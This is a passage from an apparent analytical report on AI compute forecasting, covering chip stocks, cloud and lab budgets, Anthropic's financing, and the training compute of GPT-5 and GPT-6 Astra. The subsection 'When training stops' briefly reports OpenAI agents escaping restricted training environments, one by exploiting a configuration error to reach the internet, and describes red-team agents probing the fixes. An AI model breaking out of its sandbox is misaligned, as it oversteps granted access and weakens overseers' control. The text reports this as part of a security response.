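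The illustration also implies that everyone else's chip stock must grow more slowly as OpenAI and Anthropic's share rises. The rest of the world's chips grow 2.75× a year when the two companies hold 20% of the total, 2.3× when they hold 40%, and not at all when they hold two-thirds. Beyond that, the two companies would have to take over chips that others were already using. If everyone else's stock instead kept growing 2.75× a year, the two companies would hold 62% after five years rather than 84%. The world's stock would by then have to grow 3.5× a year, so chip production would need to speed up well before their share reached its limit.

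In response to this kind of objection, Epoch AI says the two companies can grow without faster chip production as long as others have chips to give up, as in Anthropic's Colossus deal. It adds that long-term contracts already cover much of the remaining capacity, which could make further growth difficult and expensive.

Once the share stops rising, the two companies can keep growing 4× a year only if the world's stock of compute does too. Epoch AI says this would require spending to more than double every year, which probably understates the increase needed. For the stock to grow steadily at 4× a year, the capacity added each year must also grow 4×. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, spending must grow 3.1× a year. In 2025, new capacity grew 2.7× while the big cloud companies' investment grew only 1.7×, a gain of 1.6× per dollar. If that gain were repeated every year, spending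 would still have to grow 2.5× a year. At these two growth rates, spending would rise from Epoch AI's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $16–29 trillion in 2030, compared with current world output of somewhat more than $100 trillion a year.

Reaching the limit would slow growth in compute without ending it. If spending stayed flat after a year in which the stock tripled, and chips kept getting 1.3× more cost-effective each year, the stock would still grow 1.9× in the first year, 1.6× in the second and 1.5× in the third. These figures ignore retired chips.

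### What peak speed leaves out

All these shares use H100e, which compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That speed can be a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters and the stored context from memory. With a long context, it can spend more time moving data than calculating. The H100 and H200, for example, have nearly the same arithmetic speed, so Epoch AI counts each as one H100e, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB.

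Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026. It estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each AI agent request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens. The result depends on memory size, memory speed, the connections between chips and support for less precise arithmetic. A GB300, the later Blackwell model, scores eight times as high as an H200, though its peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times as high.

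This is why capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (90% interval 4.2–5.1) while peak speed grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak compute in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for serving agents. Per H100e, they provided about 2.7 times as much of this capacity as other chips.

The index also has limits. In a test with the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput Epoch AI calculated. A different context length would also change the ranking of chips. The gap between the two growth rates should narrow, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next system, the VR200, to improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2×.

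For pre-training, peak speed remains the better measure, because developers process many tokens together and can keep the arithmetic units busy. Reinforcement learning, like serving customers, depends on generating text quickly. If a GB300 has 2.5 times the peak speed of an H200 but generates text eight times as fast, it uses its arithmetic units about three times as well. Utilisation of 5% on the H200 would become about 16% on the GB300, provided that none of the gain came from less precise arithmetic. A forecaster who multiplied H100e by a fixed utilisation would miss that increase and underestimate how fast compute for reinforcement learning was growing.

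## Forecasting from budgets and financing: OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies

Sales figures show how many AI chips exist, but not how many chips companies will buy next year. Budgets give an earlier indication of those purchases, because developers and cloud companies tell investors what they plan to spend and sign contracts for computing capacity years in advance.

### From dollars to chips

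Cloud companies report their investment as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and machines. Only part of it buys AI chips:

new capacity in H100e = capex × share for AI × share for servers ÷ price per H100e

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. A rough conversion goes as follows:

1. About 75% of large cloud companies' capex goes to AI infrastructure, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). That makes $548 billion.
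2. Google spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking and 35% on data centres, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. If the others do the same, servers take $356 billion.
3. Dean assumed a price of $23,000 per H100e in 2025. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute a year later, the price falls to $17,700, and the four companies can buy about 20 million H100e.

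A second method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so $548 billion would build 14.4 GW. Data centres with that capacity, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, would provide about 17 million H100e.

Companies spend the money before the chips start running. Some of the 2026 budget pays for buildings that will house chips bought in 2027, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Anthropic links its current revenue to capacity it secured 12–18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. If new capacity grows 2.2× a year, a forecaster who ignores a one-year delay will overestimate the capacity coming online by a factor of 2.2.

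### Why the growth rate is a range

A forecast of growth needs fewer assumptions than a forecast of the level. If the shares for AI and for servers stay constant, they cancel out, leaving

growth in new capacity = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Epoch AI based its 2026 forecast on cloud companies' capex, which was growing about 70% a year. Chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so new capacity would grow 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2×. Epoch AI forecast a range of 2–3×, partly because compute had roughly tripled in 2025 on similar growth in spending.

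The table shows how much the forecast depends on the second factor. The last column adds the new chips to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them during that year.

| Change in the price of compute | Compute per dollar | Growth in new capacity | Growth in total stock, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain as in 2025 | 1.6× | 2.7× | 2.8× |
| Price per unit falls 30% | 1.43× | 2.4× | 2.6× |
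| Dollar buys 30% more | 1.3× | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| No change | 1× | 1.7× | 2.1× |
| Price per unit rises 30% | 0.77× | 1.3× | 1.9× |

The 2.5× yearly growth that Epoch AI found in quarterly chip sales fits the upper rows. But some costs are rising. High-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, and Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* reports that a shortage has sharply raised memory prices.

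Chip rental prices are rising too. Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* puts short-term prices more than 40% above their February low. It estimates that Google pays SpaceX about twice the short-term price for 110,000 Blackwell chips, because large buyers need secure capacity in one place. If an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it might rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price.

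Purchase prices and rents affect different forecasts. If memory becomes more expensive, a given amount of capex buys fewer chips. Higher rents reduce the compute that a developer such as Anthropic gets for its budget, but they don't change the number of chips in the world, at least at first.

### The cloud companies' budgets

The four largest spenders raised their plans for 2026 sharply in the first half of the year. Fitzgerald gives these figures, in billions of dollars:

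| Plan as of | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | 140 or more (estimate) | 640 or more |
| July 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The October total is 76–80% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Microsoft cut its figure because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so a lower budget can reflect a supply shortage.

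Even estimates of past growth depend on the accounting. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* includes Oracle as well and reports $230 billion, up 118%. Adding Oracle cannot by itself explain the difference, because the five-company figures imply a lower total for the third quarter of 2025 than the four-company figures do. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which let a company acquire equipment without paying for it up front, and this may explain much of the difference.

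Analysts have underestimated this spending. Their consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). That revision is a reason to doubt the consensus for later years. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the consensus rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays nearly flat until 2030. If that forecast proved right and compute per dollar grew 1.3× a year, the capacity added each year would grow about 1.8× in 2027 and only about 1.3× a year after that.

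### OpenAI's plans

At $2 per H100-hour, the $50 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026 buys 25 billion hours, or 2.9 million H100e running all year. The same budget would buy 3.7 million H100e if prices fell by a factor of 1.3, or 2.2 million if they rose by that factor.

OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI reads this as perhaps 12 GW, which would mean growing 2.5× a year from 1.9 GW in late 2025. Growth would be 2.3× a year at 10 GW and 2.8× at 15 GW. If OpenAI filled all the added capacity with GB200s, 12 GW would hold about 14 million H100e, and newer chips would raise that number.

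Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported in July that OpenAI had raised its projected compute spending through 2030 from roughly $600 billion to $750 billion after new agreements with cloud companies. In September, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported a figure of $856 billion from a July presentation to investors. Since both higher figures date from July, they may count different things and are not necessarily successive increases.

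The totals imply slower growth than their size suggests, assuming each covers 2026 to 2030, with annual spending that starts at $50 billion and grows by a constant percentage.

| Total through 2030 | Growth in spending per year | Spending in 2030 | Growth in compute at 1.3× per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45× | $220 billion | 1.9× |
| $750 billion | 1.57× | $300 billion | 2.0× |
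| $856 billion | 1.64× | $365 billion | 2.1× |

OpenAI's spending has recently grown threefold a year, so even the largest plan implies a marked slowdown. If capacity reaches 12 GW in 2027, growth in the later years must be even slower. OpenAI may raise the plan again, however. Its forecast of its 2028 cash burn rose from $11 billion to $47 billion to $85 billion in about a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

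### Anthropic's spending

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. It spent more that quarter than in the first half of the year.

Anthropic's compute probably grew less than its spending on compute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that $5 billion of compute capacity came from short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. In the second quarter, compute cost 48% of revenue, or about $5.6 billion, based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Spending rose 1.8-fold in three months. If the short-term capacity cost twice the normal price and Anthropic had used none before, its compute rose only about 1.3-fold.

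Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of compute through 2045. The payments are uneven. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, about 2.6 times the current rate, whereas spreading the full commitment evenly would come to less than $50 billion a year. Not all of this is binding. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month into 2029, but can leave with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

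### How Anthropic pays for its expansion

A developer cannot carry out such plans unless somebody lends the money. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines whether lenders would, using a case study of the $50 billion US expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025. At the time, Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, and much of the financing was arranged before its revenue surged in 2026.

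The chips and the buildings have separate financing. For the chips, investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose:

1. The company borrows the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems.
2. Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
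3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, and its holders are repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. The gap of 2.75 percentage points reflects both the missing guarantee and the later repayment, so Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most that much to the lenders.

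Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. The companies lease the buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic's promise to pay rent was enough to attract lenders once larger companies shared the risk, so it did not need $50 billion in cash. Developers now earn far more than Anthropic did then, so they should be able to support larger loans. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone present the chip deal as the start of a programme for more than 20 GW through 2028.

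The evidence is good for deals of this size but weaker for the whole programme. Twenty gigawatts on the same terms would require about $690 billion of debt for chips alone, almost as much as the four cloud companies' capex for 2026. Broadcom's guarantees would have to grow to about $580 billion. Only 13% of the original chip debt had no guarantee.

The guarantors themselves depend on the AI boom. Google's capex and other needs exceeded the cash from its operations by $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimated that capex at five cloud companies was growing 70% a year while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. If the two were equal in late 2026 and kept growing at those rates, capex would be 1.9 times cash flow two years later, and the companies would need outside money for nearly half of their capex. The credit-rating firm Moody's warned that such spending could "threaten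 credit quality", according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. S&P, another rating firm, cut Oracle to one notch above junk.

### If revenue falls short

Lenders and guarantors ultimately rely on spending by the developers' customers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and then $16.8 billion. The latest quarterly increase, 45%, would more than quadruple revenue if sustained for a year, but it was much smaller than the previous one.

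Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the danger of committing to compute too early. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*, he says that a company with $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027 would go bankrupt if its revenue were $800 billion, and that tenfold growth arriving a year late would be enough to cause this.

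Revenue has kept up so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. But forecasting from their budgets also means forecasting their sales, and if sales disappoint, both developers are likely to cut spending at the same time.

### Counting the same project twice

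One data centre can appear in several companies' announcements. In Anthropic's chip deal, the equipment company has up to $34.5 billion of debt, Broadcom books revenue from the systems, and Anthropic owes five years of lease payments. A forecaster who added these up would count over $100 billion of investment for equipment worth about a third of that.

OpenAI's announcements are harder to separate because a deal for chips and a deal for a data centre can cover the same gigawatt. In 2025 it announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD for more than 30 GW in total. Building that much at $38 billion per gigawatt would cost about $1.1 trillion, more than OpenAI's largest spending plan through 2030. The total may be higher because it counts some capacity twice or because some of the rent is due after 2030.

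A Chinese report by 鲍 and 张, *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, shows how these commitments become revenue and spending for other companies in the supply chain. OpenAI has contracted for 6 GW from Oracle, most of it still in development. The rent is part of both OpenAI's spending and Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue. When Oracle buys chips for the sites, the purchases count as Oracle's capex and the chipmakers' sales. OpenAI has also agreed to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years and $250 billion with Microsoft on an undisclosed schedule, so the contract totals cannot simply be added to a plan that ends in 2030.

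Measuring spending at only one point in the chain avoids double counting but can leave gaps. The four cloud companies' capex excludes Anthropic's TPU systems, because a separate company buys them. It may also exclude most of the $41 billion cost of Meta's data centres in Louisiana and Texas, because Meta is paying only a fifth of that and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Chip sales include both kinds of project once, so they are a better basis for estimating the world total, while developers' own spending is better for estimating the frontier's share.

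### The unknown training share

Neither total shows how much compute will go to training, and Anthropic doesn't disclose its training share. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, including training, and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers in 2025.

OpenAI's February projection for investors put its spending on training and running models through 2030 at $665 billion, of which nearly $440 billion, or 66%, was for training, The Decoder reports. It is unclear whether "training" includes experiments and other research. Dean's 40% for 2024 covered only training runs, and Denain and Wu's estimates imply that final training runs took about 7% of that year's compute spending.

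Applied to OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026, at the 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar of a rented H100, these shares give very different totals:

| Share of spending | Dollars | FLOP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (OpenAI's projection for training) | $33 billion | 2.3 × 10^28 |
| 40% (all training runs) | $20 billion | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| 7% (final runs only) | $3.5 billion | 2.5 × 10^27 |

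## GPT-5: a smaller training run from a larger fleet of chips

A company's budget and chip fleet can grow quickly while its main model's training run shrinks. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below its estimate for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's chip capacity roughly quadrupled that year. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT generation used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 used perhaps 2.5 times as much as GPT-4.

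### How large the two runs were

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days. It based the number of chips on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another analyst's estimate. It thinks the run lasted from May to September 2024. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.7 × 10^26. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.7 × 10^26.

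Other evidence points to a similar size. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" over GPT-4. If he meant training compute, that would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A comment in the forum discussion *How to update if pre training is dead* implies 3–6 × 10^26 FLOP. Tootoonchian also said no single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to train across several. If some were outside Goodyear, an estimate based on that site could be too low.

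For GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated the compute for pre-training and added reinforcement learning as a fraction of it:

total = pre-training compute × (1 + reinforcement-learning share)

It assumed that reinforcement learning took 10–200% as much compute as pre-training. For example, if GPT-5 has 100 billion active parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, pre-training would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total would be between 3.3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

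The range is wide because the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing so fast. Until about September 2024, Epoch AI says, most language models used 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. By one estimate it cites, developers could then increase the post-training compute for reasoning models tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute grows from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months, so a small error in estimating how far OpenAI had scaled post-training by mid-2025 changes the total considerably.

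The ranking of the two models is more certain than either figure. In the example, even the highest total for GPT-5 is below the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would match GPT-4.5's middle estimate only if its reinforcement learning had used eight times as much compute as its pre-training.

### Why OpenAI chose a smaller model

New post-training methods made it much cheaper to improve a model. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling the pre-training compute, but it would add only $4 million to the cost instead of $400 million. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. The model would then cost $22 million instead of $202 million.

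Applying the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 would have taken longer and cost more than applying them to a smaller model, because post-training needs many experiments in which the model attempts tasks over and over. It also needs good training tasks, which take time to design and collect. OpenAI was in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5.

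A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it, a process called distillation.

OpenAI also had too few chips to spare for a much larger run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. This fits the estimate of 386,000 H100e, since some of the GPUs were older, slower A100s. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips and probably more, occupying about half the fleet for three months. Josh You said this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips for customers and experiments.

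Other developers made similar choices. Epoch AI finds that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Forecasters therefore can't estimate how much compute the best models use by simply extending the trend in the largest ones.

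### Where the rest of OpenAI's compute went

Epoch AI's finding that final training runs accounted for only a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research and development spending depends mostly on GPT-4.5. To match spending with models, Epoch AI counted the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It estimated the training FLOP for each model except GPT-4.5 and converted those estimates into dollars.

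| Model | Compute, 10th–90th percentile |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4o mini | 1–10 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 1–100 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Reasoning models, from o1-preview to o3 | 1–30% of the base model's compute |
| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute |

At middle values, GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million and all the others together about $70 million. The total is close to Epoch AI's own estimate of around $480 million. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, the top of its range, final runs would have accounted for only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

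The $5 billion is uncertain too. It comes from investor documents dated September 2024, which include a projection for the last quarter. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of the two that Epoch AI assumed, the total rises to $7 billion and the share spent on final runs falls to 7%. As a check, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue and was losing a lot of money, so total compute spending of over $6 billion is plausible.

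Experiments take so much because a developer at the frontier has to find out which methods work before committing to a large run. Denain and Wu suggest that companies further behind can copy what works and put more of their compute into final runs. The Chinese developer MiniMax seems to fit this, with 22.6%. But its share falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, and Z.ai's is about the same, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. (The 12.2% is somewhat too low, because it leaves the research for Hailuo in the total.)

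Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and leaked accounts allow a rough check. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, probably mostly for running models for customers. If all of it was compute, it made up 46% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute, leaving 54% for research and development.

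The accounts also show $19.2 billion in research and development expenses, of which $10.6 billion went to Microsoft. If that was all compute, the research share was at least 65%. The two readings can't both be right, because $7.5 billion and $10.6 billion add up to more than the cloud bill. An even split is reasonable, but research may have taken somewhat more.

These figures exclude the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that this was up to 25% as much as OpenAI's whole fleet used. Including it would lower research and development's share to about 40% of the combined total.

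### One company's year from both ends

A rough calculation illustrates the gap between GPT-5's compute and OpenAI's total compute. It combines Epoch AI's estimates with assumed utilisation rates and is not a published estimate.

1. OpenAI used about 1 million H100e on average in 2025. At $2 an hour, its $16.3 billion would rent about 930,000 for the year, which is close.
2. At 30% utilisation, 1 million H100e perform 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, or about 10^28.
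3. Half of that, 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, went to research and development.
4. GPT-5's run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 0.5% of the total and 1% of the research half.

GPT-5's training probably used a larger share of OpenAI's chip time than of its FLOP, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Suppose reinforcement learning took half as much compute as pre-training and ran at 10% utilisation, while pre-training ran at 40%. The whole run would have used about 0.8% of the year's chip time. OpenAI's fleet was smaller when it trained GPT-5, before August, but even the average fleet of the first half of the year could have performed 5 × 10^25 FLOP in three or four days.

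Estimating OpenAI's research and development compute spending from the GPT-5 run gives a much lower total. At $2 per H100-hour, GPT-5 would have cost $70 million to train at 40% utilisation, or $140 million with the slower reinforcement learning. In 2024, GPT-4.5 accounted for about 85% of the cost of final runs, and final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute. If the same shares had held for GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI would have spent $0.9–1.7 billion on research and development compute. Epoch AI puts projected spending at around $9 billion, five to ten times as much.

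Several things could fill this gap:

- OpenAI may have spent more on experiments relative to final runs.
- It trained other models, including some that it may never have released.
- Existing models produced synthetic data to train new ones.
- Late in the year, when the fleet was largest, OpenAI may already have been training models for 2026.
- GPT-5's run may have been larger than estimated. Doubling it would halve the gap.

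Public information doesn't show how much each contributed. Synthetic data also makes it unclear what counts as part of a training run. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training text. Including GPT-4.5's run would raise GPT-5's total about sixfold.

### GPT-6 and the runs of 2026

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Expanding post-training had added little to a run's total compute only because post-training started small. Epoch AI expected post-training to use as much compute as pre-training within about a year, after which tripling it again would nearly double the compute for the whole run. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly. Epoch AI warned that shortages of pre-training data or reinforcement-learning tasks could still limit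 training compute.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also expects the rapid growth in reinforcement learning to end. Using OpenAI's benchmark results, he finds that a model typically needs 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to gain as much as it would from 100 times more compute when answering questions. But he expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to come from letting models reason for longer, which raises the cost of serving them. His argument therefore supports the view that the savings behind GPT-5 will end, but not necessarily that much larger training runs will return.

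OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, supports Epoch AI's prediction. The company said the model's training run was its largest yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run took place at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was the first on more than 100,000 GPUs, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports.

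PC Gamer describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell NVLink72 system. This must be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million. That is about 18 million H100e, ten times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

Calculating a training run's FLOP requires the length of the run as well as the number of chips. If each GPU is a GB200, 100,000 of them equal 253,000 H100e. The table assumes 40% utilisation.

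| Length of the run | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 90 days | 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 150 days | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the run would pass the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 after about a month and Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP after about two. This overestimates the run's compute if OpenAI spent much of the time on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but the share of each is unclear. Astra may be the first model above 10^27 FLOP, or it may fall well short. Nesov's hardware-based forecast for a 2026 model, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, is within the range.

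Grok 4's training run is the largest known, but Epoch AI had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so larger runs may have gone unrecorded. OpenAI's largest run very likely grew again in 2026, by an unknown amount.

The following comparison of OpenAI's flagship training runs with its total compute assumes that Astra's run took 90 days and used 16-bit arithmetic. The 2026 capacity is what $50 billion would rent at $2 an hour.

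| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average capacity (H100e) | 230,000 | 1 million | 2.9 million |
| Year's compute at 30% utilisation (FLOP) | 2.2 × 10^27 | 9.5 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| Flagship run | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Compute of that run (FLOP) | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Run's share of the year's compute | 12% | 0.5% | 3% |

From 2024 to 2025, the flagship training run shrank to about a fifth of its size while OpenAI's total compute grew more than fourfold. The next year, the run grew 16-fold while the total grew less than threefold. Over both years, the run grew an average of about 1.7× a year and the total about 3.5×. The size of Astra's run is an assumption, but the run would have to be about four times larger to make up the same share of OpenAI's total compute as GPT-4.5's did.

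The next run may be much bigger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer. If the GPUs perform like the GB200, running them all for 90 days at the same utilisation would provide about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

### When training stops

A developer can also have the chips for a run and decide not to use them. OpenAI did this twice in 2026 after its AI agents broke out of the restricted environments in which it trained or tested them. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

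The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. During it, OpenAI tightened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to escape from them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models restarted 11 days after the pause began.

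The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of the year. If they had idled half the fleet throughout, OpenAI would have lost about 3.4% of its yearly compute. The real loss was probably smaller, because the company could use some of the chips for other research or for customers. Even a 3.4% loss is much smaller than the uncertainty in the size of its fleet. The effect on a single run is larger, since a 25-day interruption makes a 90-day run take 28% longer. Even so, Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November.

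## How contradictions between the forecasts are found

From 2024 to 2026, the compute used in OpenAI's main training run grew about 1.7× a year, and the company's total compute grew about 3.5× a year. The two rates measure different things, so they don't conflict. Many forecasts that seem to contradict each other also differ in this way, so the first step in finding real contradictions is to check what each forecast covers.

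| Case | What it covers | Starting data | Growth per year | Horizon | Value for 2027 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend | Largest run | Recorded training runs | 4–5× | Open | 0.8–1.3 × 10^28 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run | Company finances and compute prices | 1.9× | Past 2050 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's study of limits, 2024 | Largest run | Llama 3.1 and the trend | 4.1× | 2030 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
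| Dean | All training at the leading company | Chip production | 3.0× | 2027 | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| Kumar and Manning | All recorded training | Epoch AI's database and Dean's forecast | 4.1× | 2028 | 2.9 × 10^28 |
| Epoch AI's chip counts | All AI chips, all uses | Chipmakers' revenue | 2.6× | None | 8 × 10^29 |
| OpenAI's budget | One company, all uses | Spending plans | 1.9–2.1× | 2030 | 5–6 × 10^28 |
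| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra | One company's main run | Estimates of chips and run length | 1.7× | None | |

The 2027 values are rough. The trend starts from Grok 4 in July 2025. The value for chip counts assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6× a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The values for chip counts and OpenAI's budget assume 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation.

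The highest value, which covers every AI chip in the world, is almost 600 times the lowest, which covers a single training run. The three forecasts of the largest run differ only by a factor of about nine. Epoch AI's trend and its study of limits use almost the same growth rate, but the study starts from Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Grok 4 used 13 times as much compute a year later.

### Six growth rates

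The most quoted growth rates also describe different quantities.

| Growth per year | What grows | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3× | Combined compute of all recorded runs | 2017–2023 |
| 4–5× | Compute of the largest runs | 2010–2024 |
| 4× | OpenAI's chip capacity | 2023–2025 |
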